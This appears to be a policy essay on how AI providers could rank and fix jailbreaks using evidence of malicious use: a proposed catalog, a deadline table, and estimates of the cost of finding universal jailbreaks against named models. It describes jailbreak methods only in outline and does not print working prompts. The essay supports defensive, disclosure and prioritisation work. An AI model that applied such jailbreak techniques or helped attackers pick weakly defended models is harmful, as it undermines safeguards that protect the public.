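By this calculation, the provider should fix the minor jailbreak first. But while the provider can check its figure of 2,000 uses against its records and correct it next month, the 1 in 10,000 chance is little more than a guess, because nobody has a record of attacks with the severe jailbreak. If the true chance is above 1 in 5,000, the severe jailbreak has the higher expected harm.

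Waiting for more data won't settle whether the monthly chance of an attack is above or below 1 in 5,000. Even if the chance stayed constant, the provider would need about 15,000 months (1,250 years) without an attack to be 95% confident that it was below that level.

Accounting for uncertainty can reverse the order. If the provider thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, the average is 0.055% and the expected harm is $2.75 million, almost three times that of the minor jailbreak. Most of that total comes from the higher estimate, so a provider that uses only its lowest plausible estimate will badly underestimate the danger.

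Likelihood shouldn't decide the order of fixes when one successful jailbreak could be catastrophic and nobody can show that its probability is acceptably low. The provider should block such a jailbreak first, at least temporarily, and use evidence of attacks to rank the others. Some people would also argue that a catastrophe is worse than its expected harm suggests, because a society can recover from many small losses but perhaps not from one enormous loss, though the example doesn't depend on that assumption.

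Anthropic took a similar approach when it broadly blocked biology questions without waiting for someone to try to make a weapon. It did so because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", and its own tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help that wasn't available elsewhere. The block left many innocent users with a weaker model for about two months, until the company could separate harmful questions from harmless ones more precisely.

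One objection is that software has the same problem. A critical flaw in a power station's control system should be fixed even if attackers have never exploited it. The hospital's records flaw is a smaller example. CISA already makes an exception for flaws like these by setting a three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous unlisted ones.

This reply is mostly right. Observed use was never supposed to be the only signal in software, so the need for an exception doesn't make the comparison useless. But the other signals can give less help with jailbreaks. EPSS was trained on thousands of exploited flaws, while nobody has even a small collection of catastrophic jailbreak attacks to train a model on. A model trained on common misuse could give a severe jailbreak a low probability because its training data contained nothing similar.

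The exception also needs a limit, because almost any jailbreak of a powerful model might look like an emergency to someone, as Amazon's did to the US government. Before a finding gets priority over everything else for more than a few days, someone should test whether it gives attackers serious help that they can't easily get elsewhere. As of June 2026, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor. If Anthropic was right, none would have qualified for the exception, and evidence of use could have helped rank them all.

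## How could an exploitation signal for jailbreaks be built?

With its existing logs and investigators, an AI provider could start recording which jailbreaks attackers use. Predicting which ones they will use next would be much harder, because nobody has collected enough past cases to learn from.

Existing proposals mostly deal with how to report, rate and share jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposes a standard report form for flaws in AI systems. The form would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it breaks, and include tags to help prioritize it. For flaws in a model's output, the paper also recommends statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the unwanted result. These statistics measure how reliably a jailbreak works but not how often attackers use it.

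The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to keep updating their threat models, which describe who might misuse an AI model and how, using sources such as threat intelligence and incident reports. The industry group therefore accepts that evidence of real misuse should influence safeguards, but its advice covers general planning and doesn't address which jailbreak to fix first.

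The catalog entry, decision table and work queue below illustrate how a provider could use such evidence. No organization has proposed or tested them, and all their numbers, including the deadlines, are invented.

### A catalog entry

Each entry would cover one technique family instead of one exact wording. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) usually adapted the method behind a public jailbreak prompt instead of copying the prompt word for word. They expected exact copies to work less well because providers block widely shared prompts.

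They sorted these methods into 67 building blocks. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the rest strengthen it, disguise it or follow it up. There are more than 100 million valid combinations.

FAR.AI's method for recognizing near-duplicates could help define a family. It divides the number of building blocks two jailbreaks share by the number that appear in either one, ignoring blocks common to all the jailbreaks. If one jailbreak combines a persona, a false claim of authority and a translation, and another combines the same persona and claim with a text encoding, they share two of four blocks, an overlap of 50%. A catalog could put jailbreaks in the same family if they have the same main block and overlap by at least half.

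This rule wouldn't work for every jailbreak. FAR.AI tested single messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, so its building blocks don't describe an attacker who spreads a task over many sessions and accounts. Investigators would have to define that family of attacks by a pattern of behavior.

| Field | What it records | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and severity | A neutral number, a severity level and the date of the assessment | Everyone |
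| Method | Building blocks, sample prompts and a test set | Affected providers and approved testers |
| Affected models | Model versions, success rates and the date of the last test | Affected providers and approved testers |
| Evidence level | The highest level reached, with first and last dates for each level | Everyone, after a delay |
| Last search | When each provider last searched its records, and how thoroughly | Everyone, in summary |
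| Mitigation status | None, temporary, retrained classifier, or impossible to recall | Everyone, once a fix is in place |
| Case evidence | Conversations, accounts and investigators' notes | Only the provider that holds them |

The evidence level would be one of four:

- **Unreported:** nobody is known to have published the technique or tried it maliciously.
- **Public:** someone has published or is selling enough detail to reproduce it.
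- **Attempted:** someone with a malicious purpose has tried it, even if the safeguards blocked the attempt.
- **Successful malicious use:** an attempt of that kind produced output that would help cause harm.

The entry needs a separate date for each level because a technique can be in malicious use without being public. The top level doesn't require proof of harm, which providers rarely have.

To record an attempt as malicious, an investigator would need evidence beyond the prompt, such as the rest of the account's activity or an outside tip, and a second investigator would have to agree. The technique would also have to work on at least one deployed model. Unlike the KEV catalog, this one wouldn't require a known fix, because a provider most needs to know about the jailbreaks it can't yet block.

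An entry would become dormant after 90 days without malicious use, if someone had looked for such use and the technique no longer worked in a retest. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. The entry would become active again if an investigator found new malicious use or the technique worked on a new model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro warns that a shared jailbreak can keep working on released copies of an open-weight model indefinitely, so an entry for such a model might never become dormant.

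### What to keep confidential

The method and the list of affected models would be the most useful fields to an attacker, especially together. FAR.AI already keeps operational details out of its public results. It published how many jailbreaks worked on each named model, and it offers the full version to governments, AI developers and established security researchers who request it.

The evidence level is less sensitive, but publishing it immediately could still help attackers. Someone who saw a new "Attempted" entry the day after trying an unusual technique could guess that the provider had noticed. Publishing updates in quarterly batches would make that harder.

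Secrecy can also protect a provider from embarrassment. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, object that the nondisclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs can keep researchers silent even after a fix. They propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the provider has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. The same time limit would suit the catalog, because a provider could otherwise hide an entry by never finishing the fix.

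### From evidence to a deadline

A decision table can set deadlines for fixes by combining the evidence level with severity, as CISA does for software. "Catastrophic" means the jailbreak could substantially help attackers cause mass deaths or similar damage, and they couldn't easily get this help elsewhere. "Serious" means it gives an experienced attacker real help, but the consequences would be less extreme. "Minor" means it helps slightly more than existing tools do. A jailbreak that helps no more than existing tools gets no deadline.

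| Severity | Unreported | Public | Attempted | Successful malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Serious | 30 days | 14 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| Minor | Next update | Next update | 30 days | 14 days |

Deadlines in the serious and minor rows also depend on automation (whether attackers can run the jailbreak by script, without skilled prompting) and exposure (whether anyone can sign up to use the affected model). The possible deadlines are 1 day, 7 days, 14 days, 30 days and the next update. If both conditions hold, the deadline moves one step earlier in this list, and if neither holds, it moves one step later.

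The deadline applies to a first mitigation, such as a broader block or a restriction on who can use the model. A classifier that doesn't block legitimate users may take weeks to build.

For a cyber jailbreak, the assessor could take severity from the capability gain and breadth scores in CJS. Using the overall CJS level would count publication twice, since Anthropic includes discoverability in the total.

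If nobody has searched the provider's records for the technique in the past 30 days, the provider must use at least the "Attempted" column. Otherwise it could get a longer deadline by not searching.

Suppose a provider has three findings and has searched its records for all of them:

| Finding | Severity | Evidence | Automated? | Open to anyone? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: builds fake login pages in harmless-looking pieces | Minor | Successful malicious use | Yes | Yes | 7 days |
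| B: gives expert help with making a virus more transmissible; reported in confidence | Catastrophic | Unreported | No | Yes | 1 day |
| C: writes working exploits; posted on a forum | Serious | Public | No | Yes | 14 days |

A provider that went by severity alone would fix B, then C, then A. A provider using the table would fix A before C, because criminals are already using A and the search found only curious people trying C. If an investigator later finds one malicious attempt to use C, the deadline for fixing C drops to 7 days, or to 1 day if the attempt succeeded.

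The provider should block B at once, whether or not there is evidence that anyone has used it, perhaps by sending all virology questions to a weaker model. It should also have an independent expert check within a week whether the help is really that valuable. If the expert finds the same information in textbooks, B loses its priority and virologists can use the original model again.

The table's weakest point is the boundary between "serious" and "catastrophic". Which side a jailbreak falls on can change its deadline from 30 days to 1, and evidence of attacks can't determine where the boundary should be.

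### Predicting the next attacks

A model like EPSS needs an outcome to predict. For jailbreaks, the outcome could be whether at least one participating provider records a malicious attempt to use a given jailbreak family in the next 30 days. Counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones gives the model more cases and makes the outcome depend less on how good each provider's safeguards are. The families would have to be fairly narrow, or nearly every one would have an attempt each month.

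An exploitation signal might take into account whether a jailbreak technique is public or for sale, how many models it works on, how much skill it takes, what it adds to existing tools and whether attackers have used it before. It could also include how much each building block raises or lowers the success rate, which Timm and colleagues measured.

Other measurements describe the model instead of the jailbreak. A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, measures how far a system's safety results fall when testers apply widely known jailbreaks. The group calls this drop the Resilience Gap. It could help predict which systems a public jailbreak will work on, but not whether anyone will use it for harm.

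The main obstacle is collecting enough positive cases, meaning jailbreak families that attackers have used. A common rule of thumb for simple statistical models is at least ten positive cases per feature. With 16 features, as in the first version of EPSS, a jailbreak model would need about 160. If providers together cataloged 200 new families a year and attackers used 10% of them, collecting 160 would take eight years, and by then the early cases would involve AI models no longer in use. Collecting enough for a model with five features would take two and a half years.

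Until then, analysts could write down their own probability of exploitation for each family every month and compare it with what happened. This would produce usable estimates from the start and show whether the analysts consistently overestimated or underestimated the risk. They shouldn't use this method for catastrophic jailbreaks, which have no record of attacks to compare with.

### Does the cost of a jailbreak predict its use?

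FAR.AI's leaderboard offers another possible feature, the cost of finding a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues put together 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks, and an experienced tester designed another 500. In June and July 2026, the team tried these on four leading models with harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

To save money, they tested in stages. A combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of another 24. They called it universal if it then worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area.

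| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks from the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had labeled, so the true counts may be higher.

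The averages for Grok and Gemini come from dividing what FAR.AI spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and ten versions of the same idea are harder to come across than ten different ideas. FAR.AI therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm a first jailbreak in each area:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes a quick screen of 8 attempts. Only combinations that pass the screen get the full test of 103 attempts. N is the number of combinations tested, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so N ÷ W is roughly how many combinations the attacker must try to find one that passes both. R is 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all different and rises as they become more alike.

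Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests and R is 2. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per combination, so the cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $87.50.

By this method, a first jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range was $307 to $581. But random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. Because a model can be weak in one area and strong in another, a prediction would need a separate cost for each area.

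The estimated minimum cost is $14,200 wherever the random search found nothing, for both Grok and Fable 5. This figure reflects how much FAR.AI tested, so it can't be used to rank the models that resisted the search.

Cost probably predicts less about attackers' behavior than these large differences suggest. Almost anyone planning a serious crime can afford either $58 or $278. The estimates also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and they cover the search for a new jailbreak. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, the next attacker pays almost nothing to find it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

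FAR.AI's tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more effective against strong safeguards. Gleave and Barton-Cooper mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests, to help with cyberattacks. A high cost in those tests is therefore weak evidence that determined attackers will fail.

Nor did FAR.AI check whether the answers were accurate or would really help an attacker.

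Cost may be more useful for predicting which models attackers will choose. Researchers could test this by comparing the costs with the malicious use each provider records. They would have to adjust for the number of users and for how thoroughly each provider looks for misuse. A company that spends little on safeguards may also spend little on investigations, so its models could appear to have hardly any misuse.

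### Testing the signal on a queue

A provider can test its ranking with the two measures that the EPSS developers use. Suppose it has 200 open findings and time to fix 20 this month, and that it will detect malicious use of 10 of the 200 over the next 30 days.

| Rule | Findings selected | Used maliciously | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 most severe | 20 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
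| Every public jailbreak | 60 | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| Every jailbreak with a malicious attempt in the past 90 days | 12 | 5 | 50% | 42% |
| Those 12, 3 catastrophic ones, and 5 public ones that attackers can automate | 20 | 6 | 60% | 30% |

Picking at random would be 5% efficient. The combined rule finds as many of the used jailbreaks as fixing every public one would, with a third of the work. Its efficiency would be even higher without the three catastrophic findings, which no one used that month. The provider should fix them anyway, because a fake login page and a biological weapon each count as one use in both coverage and efficiency.

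These results could also be too optimistic, because the provider uses the misuse it detects both to rank jailbreaks and to check the ranking. Suppose attackers were also using 10 other findings without the provider noticing. The combined rule would select about one of them by chance, so its true coverage would be 7 of 20, or 35%, instead of 60%.

A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by having testers misuse its models from ordinary-looking accounts without warning the investigators. If the investigators caught only half of these accounts, they would probably be missing at least half of the real attackers, who have more reason to hide.

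### Who could run the catalog?

A single provider could start now, since only it can search its own records. But some providers have barely started collecting reports of jailbreaks. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has a more open program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which lets anyone submit a jailbreak without a nondisclosure agreement, report it to other companies and publish it after agreeing on the timing.

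To cover several companies' models, the catalog would need a way for those companies to share evidence. The Frontier Model Forum already has an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Using that agreement is probably the quickest route, but outsiders can't tell how much the members use it, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper want that made public. SpaceXAI doesn't appear to be a member, so a catalog built through the Forum could lack evidence about SpaceXAI's model, which was the cheapest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

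An independent body could include more companies. The 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report of a flaw to every company affected. The center is still a proposal. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and works only if the AI companies respond.

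Gleave and Barton-Cooper proposed a similar body in August 2026, as the second of two steps. Providers would first narrow their nondisclosure agreements, publish their severity rules, accept reports year-round and regularly share data on jailbreaks. An independent clearinghouse would later collect and grade reports, alert all affected companies and governments at the same time, and publish how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. It could add evidence of malicious use to those statistics only if providers supplied it, because outside researchers can report that a jailbreak works but not who else is using it.

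The US government also has a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. In his order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury to form it within 30 days with companies that volunteer. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

The clearinghouse opened on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything, according to *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026). At the launch, the government hadn't specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By mid-August, CISA and the Treasury had launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for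 AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations prioritize patches.

Gold Eagle could already handle a software vulnerability that someone found with a jailbroken model. Handling the jailbreak itself would require a wider mandate and better answers to questions about data protection. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Those notifications could supply evidence for a catalog, but they would come from one company.

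### Reasons not to share, or not to look

Privacy is a manageable obstacle if providers share their findings without the underlying conversations. Other companies need to know that attackers have used a jailbreak family, on what dates and roughly how often, but not the customer's name or messages. Investigators still have to read private conversations to establish that the use was malicious, and they may have nothing to read for customers whose data the provider doesn't keep. The entry should therefore record how much of the provider's traffic the search didn't cover.

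Competition law limits what rival companies can agree on. Exchanging technical details of an attack is probably low-risk, but agreeing to delay a release or refuse a particular customer could look like collusion. An independent body could collect the evidence and give each company only what it needs for its own fixes, and each company would still make its own commercial decisions. Clear legal guidance from governments would still help, because cautious company lawyers may otherwise advise against sharing anything.

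If providers grade themselves, this would affect the evidence level as well as the severity rating, because they decide whether a suspicious account was malicious. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest letting researchers appeal a severity rating to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the override would be counted in published statistics. Appeals can't correct errors in misuse cases that nobody outside the company knows about, so an auditor would have to review a random sample of closed investigations.

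The hardest problem is that a provider may be better off not knowing whether jailbreaks of its model are being exploited. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's record of its model's risks could later help someone sue it for negligence. A public catalog could give providers another reason not to investigate. If one provider investigates 1,000 accounts and reports 20 exploited jailbreaks, while another investigates 10 and reports none, the first looks more dangerous.

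Publishing how thoroughly each provider searched would make that comparison fairer, and the rule about unsearched findings would remove one advantage of not searching, but providers would still fear lawsuits. A law could stop plaintiffs from using the catalog entry as evidence while leaving the underlying logs available to courts. This would protect a company for reporting misuse, but not for failing to act on it. Because the logs could still hurt the company in court, some providers would probably search for misuse only if a regulator or a large customer required it.
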